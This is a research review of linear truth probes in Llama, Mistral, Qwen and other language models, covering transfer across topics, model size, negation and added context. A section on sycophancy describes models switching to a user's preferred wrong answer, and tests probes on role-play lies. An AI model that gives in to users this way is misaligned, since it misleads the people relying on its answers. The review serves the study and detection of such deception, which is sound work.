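Part of the gain for logistic regression may come from how the experiment scales each direction. One step moves the average false statement along the probe's direction until its score matches that of the average true statement. For a mass-mean probe, this step is the whole difference between the two averages. For any other probe, it is the part of that difference that lies along the probe's direction. If the averages differ by (4, 0) and logistic regression finds the direction (1, −1), the step is (2, −2). This covers only half the distance along the first entry, so a probe can classify perfectly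 and still have a weak effect.

The gain from 13B to 70B could then mean that the direction found by logistic regression is closer to the difference between the averages in the larger model, perhaps because other features interfere less with truth. The two probes have nearly equal effects on false statements at 70B (0.55 and 0.58), which fits this explanation. Less interference would make a truth direction easier to find but would not show that it covers more topics.

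Results from the original 13B Llama suggest that step size explains only part of the gap between the logistic regression and mass-mean directions. Marks and Tegmark searched for the best multiple of each step. The logistic regression direction from city statements then raised D for false statements to 0.23, close to the mass-mean direction's 0.25, although it needed a multiple of 15 instead of 4. It was still far weaker at turning true statements false, with an average P(FALSE) − P(TRUE) of only 0.01, compared with 0.77 for the mass-mean direction.

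The fall from 0.77 to 0.58 is also hard to interpret. This experiment uses Spanish statements and changes activations at the end of each statement, but patching the 70B model revealed no summary there for Spanish statements. The direction may have less effect only because it is applied in the wrong place.

These experiments also test transfer, since the directions come from statements about cities and are tested on statements about Spanish. They show that the 13B model already used a direction shared by the two topics. They give much weaker support to the idea that truth becomes more abstract between 13B and 70B, because the result depends on which probe is used and the comparison between the two models has problems with either probe.

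It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from truth rather than plausibility. In the original 13B Llama, the mass-mean direction from likely and unlikely text raised D for false statements to 0.23, close to the result for the city direction. Truth and probability are closely correlated in the plain Spanish dataset (0.95 for Llama 2 70B), so this test does not separate them well. The reverse intervention separates them better, with P(FALSE) − P(TRUE) reaching 0.19 for the likely-text direction and 0.77 for the city direction. Marks and Tegmark also added directions at the ends of other statements in the prompt. This had no effect, so the directions do not work simply by pushing the model to output TRUE.

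### Wider material and newer models

In Llama 2, probes also transfer between datasets that go beyond short factual templates. The evidence comes from about 1,500 probes on the 13B chat model, which combine eight training methods, 18 datasets and ten layers. The datasets range from number comparisons to questions about whether a news article concerns business or sports. From layer 13 onwards, 36% of the probes reached more than 80% of the accuracy achieved by training directly on the test dataset. The best probe, trained on sorting encyclopedia entries into categories, reached 93% of that accuracy on average.

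This measure is generous. If direct training gives 90% accuracy on a two-way question, guessing keeps 56% of that accuracy, and a probe needs only 72% accuracy to keep 80%. Most of the scores also come from the easier task of comparing right and wrong answers to the same question. Because all the probes come from one model, the results don't show whether smaller models have an equally general direction.

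*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that truth probes also transfer between topics in Mistral 7B, a model outside the Llama family. When trained on five other datasets, a probe on the base model reached 94% accuracy on cities, 91% on inventors and 84% on Spanish translations. A probe from the base model also worked about as well on the instruction-tuned version as that version's own probe did, and somewhat better on the translations (89% against 84%), so instruction tuning seems to leave the truth direction largely in place.

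*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel et al., 2026) tested more varied kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical. In the instruction-tuned 70B Llama 3.3, probes trained on one kind had AUROCs above 0.95 on that kind and transferred well to the others. For example, a probe trained on definitional statements had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical ones.

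Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar pattern. If a truth direction in a recent 8B model can transfer across material this varied, general truth directions probably don't require the parameter counts at which they appeared in Llama 2. Better training may achieve much of what larger size did in Llama 2.

However, the results may overstate how well truth directions transfer in both models. Ying and colleagues chose the layer where transfer across these same kinds of truth was best. They also made false statements by altering true ones, sometimes by inserting "not", so several of the datasets share a cue in their wording. They varied the alterations to reduce this problem, but comparing the results with those of a text-only classifier would show how much of it remains.

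### General and specific directions together

A probe may fail to transfer to other topics even if the model has a general truth direction. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) found that probes trained only on TruthfulQA were near chance on average across eight other datasets. The training data may be too narrow to distinguish the general direction from the many others that fit the same data.

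Ying and colleagues looked for both general and dataset-specific truth directions in the 70B model. They trained a probe on all their datasets, which also included several kinds of lying, then repeatedly removed the probe's direction from the activations and trained a new one. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on a scenario about insider trading, and the next few also worked across all the datasets. After removing these and others shared by several datasets, they still found directions that worked on one dataset and were close to chance on the rest.

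A probe trained on one topic can pick up a mixture of general and topic-specific truth directions. If probes transfer better between topics in a larger model, that model may have a general direction that smaller models lack, or smaller models may have the same direction but too weakly for a probe trained on one topic to detect. Training probes on many topics at every model size would help distinguish these possibilities, but Ying and colleagues did this at only one size.

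Researchers can also compare the directions themselves, but the usual measure, cosine similarity, can mislead. It is 1 when two directions match and 0 when they are perpendicular. In the 70B Llama, it was near zero for most pairs of probes, including pairs that transferred almost perfectly. Activations in this model have 8,192 entries but vary mainly along fewer than 100 directions, so most of a probe's weights have almost no influence on its scores.

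Ying and colleagues instead weight the comparison by Σ, the covariance of the test activations:

similarity = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ × w₂ᵀΣw₂)

Suppose an activation has two uncorrelated entries with variances of 100 and 1. The probes (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine similarity of −0.8. Their weighted similarity is (100 − 9) / (100 + 9) = 0.83, because the probes differ only in the second entry, which varies much less than the first.

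The weighted measure accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary one. This is partly expected because the weighted measure is the correlation between two probes' scores on the test data. If an accurate probe and a transferred one give nearly the same scores, the transferred one must be accurate too. Even so, low cosine similarity alone is not enough to conclude that larger models have unrelated truth directions. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports nearly perpendicular directions in three smaller models, but it also reports that the probes failed to transfer between tasks, which the choice of similarity measure can't explain.

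A model may not rely on a truth direction even if that direction transfers well. In the 8B Llama, Ying and colleagues added truth directions while the model answered 1,024 factual questions. They measured how this changed the log-probability of the right answer relative to a wrong answer of the same type. Directions specific to one dataset raised it by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Both effects are small, and the general direction may have done worse because its training data included examples of a model agreeing with a user's mistaken answer. Answering a question is also a different task from labelling a statement TRUE or FALSE, so the result doesn't contradict the Llama 2 interventions. Nobody has run the same test on the 70B model, which would show whether general directions have more influence on answers in larger models.

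## Transfer to questions, reasoning, new wording and context

Beyond short factual sentences, truth probes work on some kinds of question but often fail on counting, arithmetic and answers that defer to a user's mistake. Few researchers have tested whether these failures shrink as models grow, and those who have found that they mostly persist.

### Questions and answers

Bao and colleagues trained probes on simple statements, some of them negated, and tested them on questions followed by a candidate answer. For MMLU, they took 50 questions from each subject and paired each with its right answer and a wrong one. For TriviaQA, they sampled 20 answers per question from the model itself.

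In Llama 3.1 8B, the probes worked on both sets and generally did better when the prompt began with worked examples. On MMLU, giving three of the five examples wrong answers made almost no difference, so the probes were responding to the final answer rather than the overall reliability of the prompt. The probes also tended to beat those trained on MMLU itself, possibly because MMLU contains many questions the model can't answer, which makes it a noisy training set.

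The practical gain on TriviaQA was modest. About 55% of the sampled answers were right, compared with 64% of those the best probe accepted. The probe accepted 80% of all answers, which implies that it accepted about 93% of the right answers and about 65% of the wrong ones.

Bao and colleagues ran these tests only on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, so these tests don't compare model sizes. They did test transfer to statements joined by "and" or "or" on all eight of their Llama models. Scores rose with general capability, but comparing these models doesn't isolate the effect of size.

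*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* found much less transfer. It covers seven datasets, including general knowledge, biology and mathematics, and uses only the models' own answers. In Qwen2.5 7B, probes transferred among three sets of general-knowledge questions, but not to or from the biology and mathematics sets. Probes trained on six datasets still scored much lower on the seventh than probes trained on it directly.

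Part of the disagreement may come from how the data pairs questions with answers. If every question appears with both a right and a wrong answer, the question's difficulty doesn't help a probe predict which answer is right. If each question appears only with the model's own answer, difficulty helps a lot, because the model gets more of the hard questions wrong. Hard biology questions have little in common with hard arithmetic questions, so a probe that relied on difficulty would transfer badly even if the model had a general truth direction.

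The paper's geometric evidence is also weaker than its title suggests. The paper calls most pairs of probes nearly orthogonal because their cosine similarity is below 0.5. But two random directions in 3,584 dimensions usually have a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of zero, so 0.3 would be substantial alignment.

A second test used sparse probes, which are trained to set most of their weights to zero. Most pairs of probes had less than 15% overlap in the activation entries they used. However, if two entries carry nearly the same truth signal, a sparse probe tends to keep one and drop the other. Two probes could therefore use entirely different entries and still work on each other's tasks. This makes the poor transfer scores better evidence for separate directions than the low overlap.

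Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) show in *Correctness Is a Direction* that useful transfer can occur despite low cosines between directions. They computed a mass-mean direction from 50 questions, then chose the answer that scored highest along it. In Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, the directions for school science questions (ARC), MMLU biology and TruthfulQA had pairwise cosines below 0.15. The ARC direction still beat choosing the most probable answer by 6 to 20 percentage points on related MMLU subjects, but it failed on TruthfulQA.

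Neither paper shows whether separation between tasks depends on model size. The three models in *The Geometries of Truth* have roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters and come from different families. Armstrong and colleagues tested five models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. The directions were partly aligned in Gemma 2 2B, but that model differs from the two smaller ones in family and training as well as size.

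### Counting and arithmetic

Poulis and colleagues varied how much computation a statement requires while keeping the underlying facts the same. Their easiest statements place one city in a country. Harder ones give the number of listed cities that are in a country, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." The hardest give counts for two countries from a list of six cities. A separate set contains equations with one, two or three operations, such as (37 + 15) − 4 = 48.

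At layer 25 of Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on single-city statements transferred well to negated statements, to pairs joined by "and", and to lists of two cities. The model can judge a two-city list by checking whether both cities are in the country, without counting. Transfer to longer lists was poor. A probe trained on two-city lists had an AUROC of 0.57 on five-city lists, while a probe trained directly on the longer lists reached 0.82. The model therefore encoded a good deal of information about whether the longer statements were true, but probes trained on the shorter ones did not find the right direction.

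Probes failed in a second way on arithmetic. A probe trained on two-operation equations scored below 0.65 on three-operation ones. But when the prompt asked whether the equation was correct, even a probe trained directly on three-operation equations reached only 0.59. In that case, linear probes had little truth signal to find, so we can't tell from the poor transfer whether the direction is general.

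The truth direction also accounts for much less of the variation among activations as tasks get harder. At layer 25, it accounted for 17% of the variation for single-city statements, but only about 1% for five-city lists and one-operation equations.

The choice of layer also affects the results. Truth directions for simple facts appeared in the early to middle layers, while those for arithmetic appeared much later. At layer 12, which Bao and colleagues used for Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on one-operation equations reached only about 0.65 on the same kind of equation. Researchers who probe only one middle layer could therefore conclude that a model lacks a truth signal when the signal appears in a later layer.

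The truth direction also changed when Poulis and colleagues asked the model to judge each statement, putting "Is the following correct?" before it and "Answer:" after it. For simple facts, the new directions were almost perpendicular to the old ones, although different wordings of the question gave similar directions. The question improved transfer from arithmetic to simple facts. Probes trained on two-operation equations had transferred weakly without it but averaged 0.96 with it. Transfer to the longer lists stayed poor.

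In one control, replacing the question with an unrelated sentence but keeping "Answer:" did not produce the same improvement. In another, keeping the question but dropping "Answer:" left the direction close to the original one. When both are present, the model is about to answer, so the probe may partly be detecting the upcoming "yes" or "no". This could help explain the improvement, since that signal would be similar across tasks.

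This study compares sizes, using Llama models of 3B and 8B and Gemma 2 models of 2B and 9B. The failure on harder factual tasks appeared in all four, with no sign that it was smaller in the larger model of either family. However, Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models themselves could judge the harder statements. If none of the four can count five cities while reading a sentence once, the failure could persist across this range of sizes but disappear in a model that can. In models that write out intermediate steps, the truth signal might appear only after those steps.

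### Unfamiliar wording

A model might also encode truth only for sentences that resemble its training text. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested this by adding typos and stray punctuation to statements, translating them into French and Spanish, and rearranging them into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*. A fresh probe was trained and tested on each altered version, so a low score means that true and false statements became harder to separate, not just that a probe trained on the original statements failed to transfer.

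They measured unfamiliarity by perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

If a model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. For OLMo, whose training data is public, statements with higher perplexity tended to contain word sequences that were rarer in that data (a correlation of −0.69).

Haller and colleagues then fitted a line to AUROC against perplexity. A steeper negative slope means separation falls faster as wording becomes less familiar. They compared probes with the model's own answers, measured by the probability it gives to "correct" when asked about the statement. The table shows slopes for the instruction-tuned Llama models on simple true/false statements and on MMLU.

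| Model | Linear probe, simple | Own judgement, simple | Linear probe, MMLU | Own judgement, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.49 | −0.71 | −1.13 | −1.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.46 | −0.64 | −1.89 | −1.95 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.98 | −0.37 | −3.35 | −0.92 |

The size comparison excludes the 1B model because its AUROC was only 0.59 on the original statements, so it had little room to fall. The other three models scored between 0.94 and 0.98 on those statements. If the results are taken at face value, the largest model has the most fragile truth signal but the most robust judgement on simple statements.

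However, the slopes are hard to compare between models. Haller and colleagues call them standardised, but a standardised slope with one predictor can't be below −1, so these values must depend on the units. Suppose AUROC falls by 20 percentage points in two models, while perplexity rises from 20 to 60 in the smaller and from 10 to 30 in the larger. The slopes are −0.5 and −1, even though both models lost the same amount of separation. Larger models generally assign lower perplexity, which could make them look more fragile than they are.

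Comparing the two methods within each model avoids this problem, because both use the same perplexities. On simple statements, the probe's slope was about 0.7 times as steep as the slope for the model's own judgement at 8B, but 2.6 times as steep at 70B. The ratio also rose on the other three datasets, so the probe's slope did get worse relative to that of the model's output.

The choice of layers may explain why the probe did not hold up on the 70B model. Haller and colleagues tried layers 16, 20, 24 and 28, the eighth-last layer and the last. These cover the second half of the 32-layer 8B model well but leave a gap of more than 40 layers in the middle of the 80-layer 70B model. Layer 33, which both Bao and colleagues and Ying and colleagues chose for Llama models of this size, lies in that gap. A probe at a better layer might have held up, since the 70B model's own judgement held up fairly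 well on simple statements.

Other families don't show the same trend. The linear probe's slope on simple statements was −0.69 for OLMo 2 at both 7B and 13B. For Gemma 3, it was 0.00 at 4B and −0.11 at 12B, but these small slopes may not mean that Gemma is robust. On several datasets, both the slope and its error were 0.00, as would be expected if the probe never learned to separate true from false.

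### Added context

Truth directions can also change when a model reads supporting text before a statement. Bao and colleagues found that probes trained on simple statements still worked in Llama 3.1 8B when the right answer depended on a passage in the prompt. The probes also worked on summaries of news articles, where "true" means faithful to the article.

Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured the change in geometry directly. They instructed models to write a response supporting a statement and another refuting it, and took the activation just before each response began. The truth vector v is the activation for the true response minus that for the false one. If v′ is the same vector when the prompt includes context, then

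cos θ = (v · v′) / (|v| |v′|), relative magnitude = |v′|² / |v|²

For example, if v = (2, 0) and v′ = (2, 2), context has rotated the vector by 45° and doubled its squared length. A probe pointing along v would still separate the two responses by the same distance, because the first entry hasn't changed. A rotation alone therefore doesn't show that a probe will fail.

In all four models tested, the vectors with and without context were nearly perpendicular in early layers and most similar in middle or later ones. Context usually lengthened the vector in the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The largest average relative magnitude was 1.34, which corresponds to a vector about 16% longer, and occurred when the context agreed with what the model had learned.

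Adarsh and colleagues also report a difference by size. In Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B, relevant context usually rotated the vector more than random text did. In the smaller Qwen3 4B and SmolLM3 3B, it usually did not, but it often lengthened the vector more. They suggest that larger models have more dimensions for representing different contexts. But the four models come from four families, so differences in training could explain the result equally well. Relevant context also often lengthened the vector more than random text did in the two larger models, so the contrast is only partial.

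The angle and relative magnitude may not measure changes in a representation of truth. For a true statement, v is the supporting activation minus the refuting one, and for a false statement it is the reverse. Relabelling a statement therefore reverses both v and v′ and leaves the angle and relative magnitude unchanged, so both measures would be the same even if every truth label were wrong. They describe how context affects the difference between supporting and refuting a claim.

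### Sycophancy and reversed expectations

Ying and colleagues found that probes transferred broadly among factual, logical, fictional and ethical statements, but this transfer did not extend to cases where the model gave in to a user's expectations. They asked the 70B Llama 3.3 science and mathematics questions on their own, then repeated them with a biography of an expert user who had a preferred answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as sycophantic lying. Probes trained on the other kinds of truth had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on these cases.

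The result was similar for what they call expectation-inverted lying. They placed ordinary true and false statements after a prompt to pretend to be a dishonest person. A false statement then does what the user asked, so they labelled the *true* statements as lies. A probe that tracked only factual truth should score near 0, while one that tracked compliance with the user's request should score near 1. The actual score was 0.55, which fits neither and could come from a mixture of the two.

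Sycophancy is one of the failures tested across the widest range of model sizes. Under slightly different probe settings, probes trained on factual, logical and fictional statements scored 0.62 on sycophancy in the 70B chat model and 0.59 in the 8B chat model. Before chat training, the score was 0.74 at both sizes, so chat training changed the scores far more than a nearly ninefold increase in size did.

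The probe that Ying and colleagues trained on all their datasets together also did well on both kinds of lying. But it can't rely on factual truth alone, because the inverted examples require it to classify a true sentence as a lie. It must also use information about what the user asked for.

### One truth direction or many

*The Geometries of Truth* concludes that models have separate truth directions for different tasks. The opposite view is that models have one general truth direction, which probes trained on narrow data recover imperfectly. Ying and colleagues argue that some truth directions apply to all tasks, some to a few related tasks, and others to only one.

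A single probe can fit every task even if the tasks share no truth direction. Suppose truth changes only the first entry of an activation for biology questions and only the second for arithmetic, while the other entry stays at zero. The probe (1, 1), which is the sum of the two task-specific directions, then separates true from false perfectly in both tasks. In *The Geometries of Truth*, the sum of the separately trained probes worked about as well as one probe trained on all seven datasets, as we would expect if the joint probe combines task-specific directions in this way.

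A better test is to leave a task out of training. If a general direction exists and the training tasks are varied enough, the probe should work on the missing task. Probes failed this test in *The Geometries of Truth*, which is the best evidence for separate directions. However, six datasets may not be enough, and a probe could rely on question difficulty in all of them.

The main evidence for a range comes from erasing information. Ying and colleagues removed everything in the activations that could linearly predict truth for one kind of statement, then trained new probes on the other kinds. Each new probe still worked perfectly on its own kind, and the probes transferred to some kinds but not others. A single shared direction is difficult to reconcile with this result, since erasing it should have damaged every probe. Fully separate directions don't fit either, because the probes would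 not transfer at all. But Ying and colleagues report this result for one 70B model, so it doesn't show how the balance between shared and separate directions changes with model size.

To find out, researchers would need to repeat the leave-one-out test on models of different sizes from one family. As with simple topics, the key measure is the performance gap between the transferred probe and one trained directly on the task. If truth directions are separate, this gap should remain as models grow, even while the direct probes improve. If there is one general direction, the gap should close as the probe is trained on more tasks, and larger models should need fewer tasks if size makes that direction more prominent. If directions range from general to task-specific, adding tasks should help only when some of them resemble the held-out one, and scale might close the gap for transfer between trivia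 and biology but not between trivia and sycophancy.

Every model in the family would also need to be able to answer the questions, and each question should appear with both right and wrong answers.

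## Negation and opposite statements

A probe trained on statements like "Paris is in France" will often score "Paris is not in France" as true. Adding "not" reverses the statement's truth but leaves most of its content unchanged, including the association between Paris and France. A probe that relies on this association misclassifies nearly every negated statement. Probes on more capable models make this error less often, but the effect of size alone is less clear. In Llama 2, which provides the best test of size, one kind of reversal disappears between 13B and 70B and another appears.

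### The interfering feature

Two features of a city statement matter here.

| Statement | Is it true? | Do the city and country match? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Japan. | No | No |
| Paris is not in France. | No | Yes |
| Paris is not in Japan. | Yes | No |

The answers agree in the first two rows, so a probe trained on plain statements cannot distinguish the features. The answers disagree in the last two rows. Marks and Tegmark suggest that models encode the second feature as "close association", and that a probe trained on plain statements picks up a mixture of association and truth.

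As with the number comparisons, the result on opposite statements depends on which feature is more prominent. If association dominates, the direction that separates true from false plain statements is opposite to the one for negated statements. If truth and association are about equally strong, the two directions are roughly perpendicular, and a probe trained on one set does little better than guessing on the other. Marks and Tegmark found that in the 13B Llama 2, the directions for city statements were opposite in earlier layers, roughly perpendicular at layer 12, and matching in later layers.

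The account also implies that training a probe on both plain and negated statements should help, because association then no longer predicts the label and the probe has to use something else. Marks and Tegmark found that adding negated city statements improved transfer, mostly to negated Spanish translations. Adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" ones also improved transfer, although the other test sets don't involve comparing numbers. This second result is better evidence that opposites help by cancelling an interfering feature, because the first could mean only that the probe had learned how to handle the word "not".

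Marks and Tegmark did not isolate the association feature, and other properties would behave the same way. One is the probability of the text. In the 70B Llama 2, its correlation with truth falls to −0.89 for negated Spanish translations.

### A general direction and a polarity-sensitive one

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turned this kind of pattern into an explicit model. They approximate the activation for a statement as

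a = μ + τG + τpP

Here μ is the average activation for the dataset, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. G is a general truth direction, and P is a truth direction whose sign depends on polarity. This gives four cases:

- true and affirmative: μ + G + P
- false and affirmative: μ − G − P
- true and negated: μ + G − P
- false and negated: μ − G + P

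True and false affirmative statements therefore separate along G + P, and negated ones along G − P. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns G + P, whose P component has the wrong sign for negated statements.

The product τp is +1 for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and −1 for both statements about Japan, matching the last column of the table above. The polarity-sensitive direction and the close-association feature therefore make identical predictions on these datasets. The two accounts differ only in how they interpret P, which could encode either whether the words go together or whether the statement would be true without the "not".

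In the 8B Llama 3, Bürger and colleagues found that G separated true number comparisons from false ones, but P did not. They infer that the model treats these statements as neither affirmative nor negated. Word association is a simpler explanation, since "fifty-one" and "sixty-two" have no special connection. A better test would use false affirmative statements that pair closely associated words, such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia."

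The model also shows when a reversal should occur. If G and P are perpendicular, the cosine between the two separating directions is

cos = (G + P) · (G − P) / (|G + P| |G − P|) = (|G|² − |P|²) / (|G|² + |P|²)

This is positive when G is longer than P, zero when they are equally long, and negative when P is longer. A mass-mean probe trained on affirmative statements should therefore label true negated statements as false, and false ones as true, exactly when P is longer than G.

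Vicidomini measured this cosine in Qwen2.5 1.5B, using facts that each appeared in all four forms. At layer 14 it was −0.415. If r is the length of P divided by the length of G, then

(1 − r²) / (1 + r²) = −0.415, so r² = 1.415 / 0.585 ≈ 2.42 and r ≈ 1.56

P would be about one and a half times as long as G, so the probe should reverse on negated statements, scoring false ones above true ones. The direction from affirmative statements did reverse, with an AUROC of 0.981 on unseen affirmative facts and 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction had an AUROC of 0.954 on the negated facts.

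The figure of 1.56 is only an illustration, because Vicidomini did not report the lengths of G and P. G and P are perpendicular only if the distance between true and false statements is the same for affirmative statements as for negated ones. If one distance were half the other, P would be 1.41 times as long as G. P would be longer than G for any pair of distances, because the cosine is negative.

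The cosine also doesn't fully account for the AUROC. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, and true and false statements were equally far apart in the affirmative and negated sets, a cosine of −0.415 would lower the AUROC from 0.981 to about 0.19. The observed value was 0.079. The scores of negated statements were therefore reversed more consistently than the angle alone implies, perhaps because they varied less along this direction.

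A second measurement also indicates that P is longer than G. Vicidomini took the difference between the true and false versions of each fact, pooled the affirmative and negated pairs, and found the direction along which these differences were largest. In Bürger and colleagues' model, the differences are 2(G + P) and 2(G − P), so this method should return whichever of G and P is longer. At layer 15, the direction had a cosine of 0.959 with P and 0.157 with G.

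### How TTPD recovers the general direction

A mass-mean probe points along G if its training set has equal numbers of true and false statements in both affirmative and negated form. The mean activation for true statements minus the mean for false ones is 2(G + P) for affirmative statements and 2(G − P) for negated ones. These two differences average to 2G because P cancels.

Bürger and colleagues' probe is called TTPD, for Training of Truth and Polarity Direction. It works in four steps:

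1. Estimate G by fitting the equation above to activations from affirmative and negated statements, with equal numbers from each dataset.
2. Use logistic regression to find a direction that separates affirmative sentences from negated ones, whether or not they are true. This is not the same as P, which separates true from false.
3. Project each activation onto both directions, and multiply the score along G by the square root of the number of tokens. Without this correction, scores along G shrink as statements get longer.
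4. Fit a second logistic regression to the two resulting numbers.

The polarity direction lets the probe use a different threshold for negated statements, which sit in a slightly different place along G. The length correction is rough. It comes from a single dataset of scientific facts, and Bürger and colleagues expect it to fail on much longer texts.

They compared TTPD with logistic regression and contrast-consistent search (CCS) on the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, training all three on both affirmative and negated statements.

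| Test | TTPD | Logistic regression | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen topics, plain and negated | 93.9% | 94.5% | 82.3% |
| Statements with "and" or "or" | 75.1% | 70.2% | 69.7% |
| Larger than | 98% | 90% | – |
| Smaller than | 97% | 87% | – |
| Clear lies and honest replies in role-play | 95% | 79% | 73% |

Logistic regression did as well as TTPD on unseen topics, so balanced training data was enough to fix the negation problem there. TTPD did better on sentence forms that were missing from the training data, but some of those gaps are uncertain because logistic regression's accuracy on the number comparisons varied by 13 to 15 percentage points between training runs. The role-play test covers only 104 replies, which one of the researchers sorted by hand. In later conference slides, Bürger and colleagues report 93.8% for a linear classifier on the same scenarios.

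Bürger and colleagues also tested whether two directions are enough. They averaged the activations for the true and the false statements in each dataset and applied principal component analysis to the averages. For affirmative statements alone, one component explained about 60% of the variation. With negated statements included, two components explained more than 60%, and they were close to G and P (cosines of 0.87 and 0.93). Adding compound statements did not produce a significant third component.

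That leaves up to 40% of the variation outside the plane. When the researchers removed G and P from the activations, a new probe could still separate true from false city statements, but a probe trained on plain and negated statements no longer transferred. This suggests the remainder is mostly specific to each topic. The averages also come from only six topics, all in English, so G could be a blend of narrower features that happen to coincide on these statements.

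### What wording alone predicts

A probe can score far below chance on opposite statements without detecting anything about truth. Garg showed this by training classifiers on short sequences of words and characters from the text, without a language model, and running them on the same transfer tests as Marks and Tegmark's mass-mean probes. Garg calls their accuracy a floor because a probe has to beat it to show that the model contributes something.

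| Trained on | Tested on | Wording only | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger than and smaller than | Translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities and negated cities | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Larger than | Smaller than | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| Cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |

In the first two rows, wording is no help and the probes are nearly perfect. Garg expresses this as the share of the possible improvement over the floor:

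(probe accuracy − floor) / (1 − floor)

This is (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.94 for the first row and 0.98 for the 70B model in the second row. Both training sets contain opposites, so these results fit the idea that balanced data isolates a general truth direction. They also show that the 13B model already had one.

The number comparisons differ because their wording nearly determines the answer. A text classifier trained and tested on "larger than" statements reached 0.99 accuracy. Statements that begin with "ninety-eight" are almost always true, and those that begin with "fifty-one" are always false. These cues indicate the opposite for "smaller than" statements, so the classifier got every one of them wrong. The 13B model's accuracy of 0.07 is close to what wording alone would produce.

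The floor of 0.35 for negated cities has another cause, memorisation. Garg's classifier learned nothing useful about new cities. But the negated set repeats every pair from the plain set with "not" inserted and the label flipped, so any pair the classifier had memorised became a wrong answer. A linear classifier memorised less and scored 0.47, so this floor depends a lot on the choice of classifier. The 70B probe's 0.37 doesn't prove that it memorised pairs too, because association would give the same result.

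Garg doesn't calculate a share of the improvement for the last two rows because guessing would score above both floors. Chance is the more useful comparison for these tests. One 70B score is well below chance, and the other is not much above it.

Testing a probe on negations of its training statements can therefore be misleading. Testing on negations from another topic avoids this problem because the probe has never seen those words paired. The second row of the table reports such a test, but only for probes trained on both affirmative and negated statements. A cleaner test of whether probes handle negation without being trained on it would train them on affirmative statements about cities and test them on negated statements about translations.

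### Number comparisons at three sizes

Marks and Tegmark plotted Llama 2's representations of "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. At 7B, the statements grouped by wording. At 13B, true statements separated from false ones, but in opposite directions for the two kinds of comparison. At 70B, the direction was the same for both. According to the interfering-feature account, number order (whether the first number is bigger) dominates at 13B and truth dominates at 70B.

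This is a change in the balance between two features. It doesn't mean the truth direction first appears between 13B and 70B, since the 13B probe trained on both kinds of comparison already transferred to Spanish translations.

At 70B, the plots make truth look stronger relative to number order than the probe accuracies suggest it is. A probe trained only on "larger than" statements scored 0.55 on "smaller than" statements. If truth were much stronger than number order, the probe should have scored close to 1. We would expect a score near 0.5 if the two features were about equally strong.

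Better training may have the same effect as greater size. TTPD scored 98% and 97% on the number comparisons using an 8B Llama 3, although the probe's training data contained no number comparisons. So this model has a truth direction that covers both "larger than" and "smaller than", despite being smaller than the 13B Llama 2. But this result doesn't show how strongly the 8B model encodes number order, because projecting onto G removes anything perpendicular to it, and a probe trained only on "larger than" might still fail.

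Marks and Tegmark's interventions on false Spanish statements complicate this account. The table shows the normalised indirect effects of mass-mean directions from training sets with and without opposites. A value of 1 is the full effect.

| Direction from | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Cities and negated cities | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Larger than | 0.71 | 0.67 |
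| Larger than and smaller than | 0.26 | 0.66 |

Adding opposite statements strengthened the effect of the city direction at both sizes. For numbers, it cut the effect by almost two thirds at 13B and made no difference at 70B, even though it made the probes more accurate. The two-feature account doesn't predict this. Under that account, adding "smaller than" statements should remove number order from the direction and leave the truth part intact, and number order should be irrelevant to whether a Spanish word means "goat". Something else in the "larger than" direction must have influenced the 13B model's answers. Marks and Tegmark call the result surprising but don't explain it.

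### Negation at different sizes

In the broadest comparison, Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements for each of six topics, then tested them on the negations of the same statements. The table shows the number of topics on which the probes still worked on the negated statements.

| Model | Base version | Chat or instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
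| Llama 2 13B | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

The count rises with model size within each generation, but it also rises from 0 to 4 between Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which are almost the same size. So training can make as much difference as going from 7B to 13B, and Bao and colleagues describe the trend in terms of capability.

The threshold for survival is low, however, because any AUROC above 0.5 counted as a success. In the two-direction model, the AUROC is 0.5 when G and P are equally long, so a topic can pass when G is only slightly longer. The count therefore shows how many topics have a longer G than P, but not how much longer. A probe with an AUROC of 0.6 on negated statements would pass and still be nearly useless. The two 70B versions also differ by only one topic.

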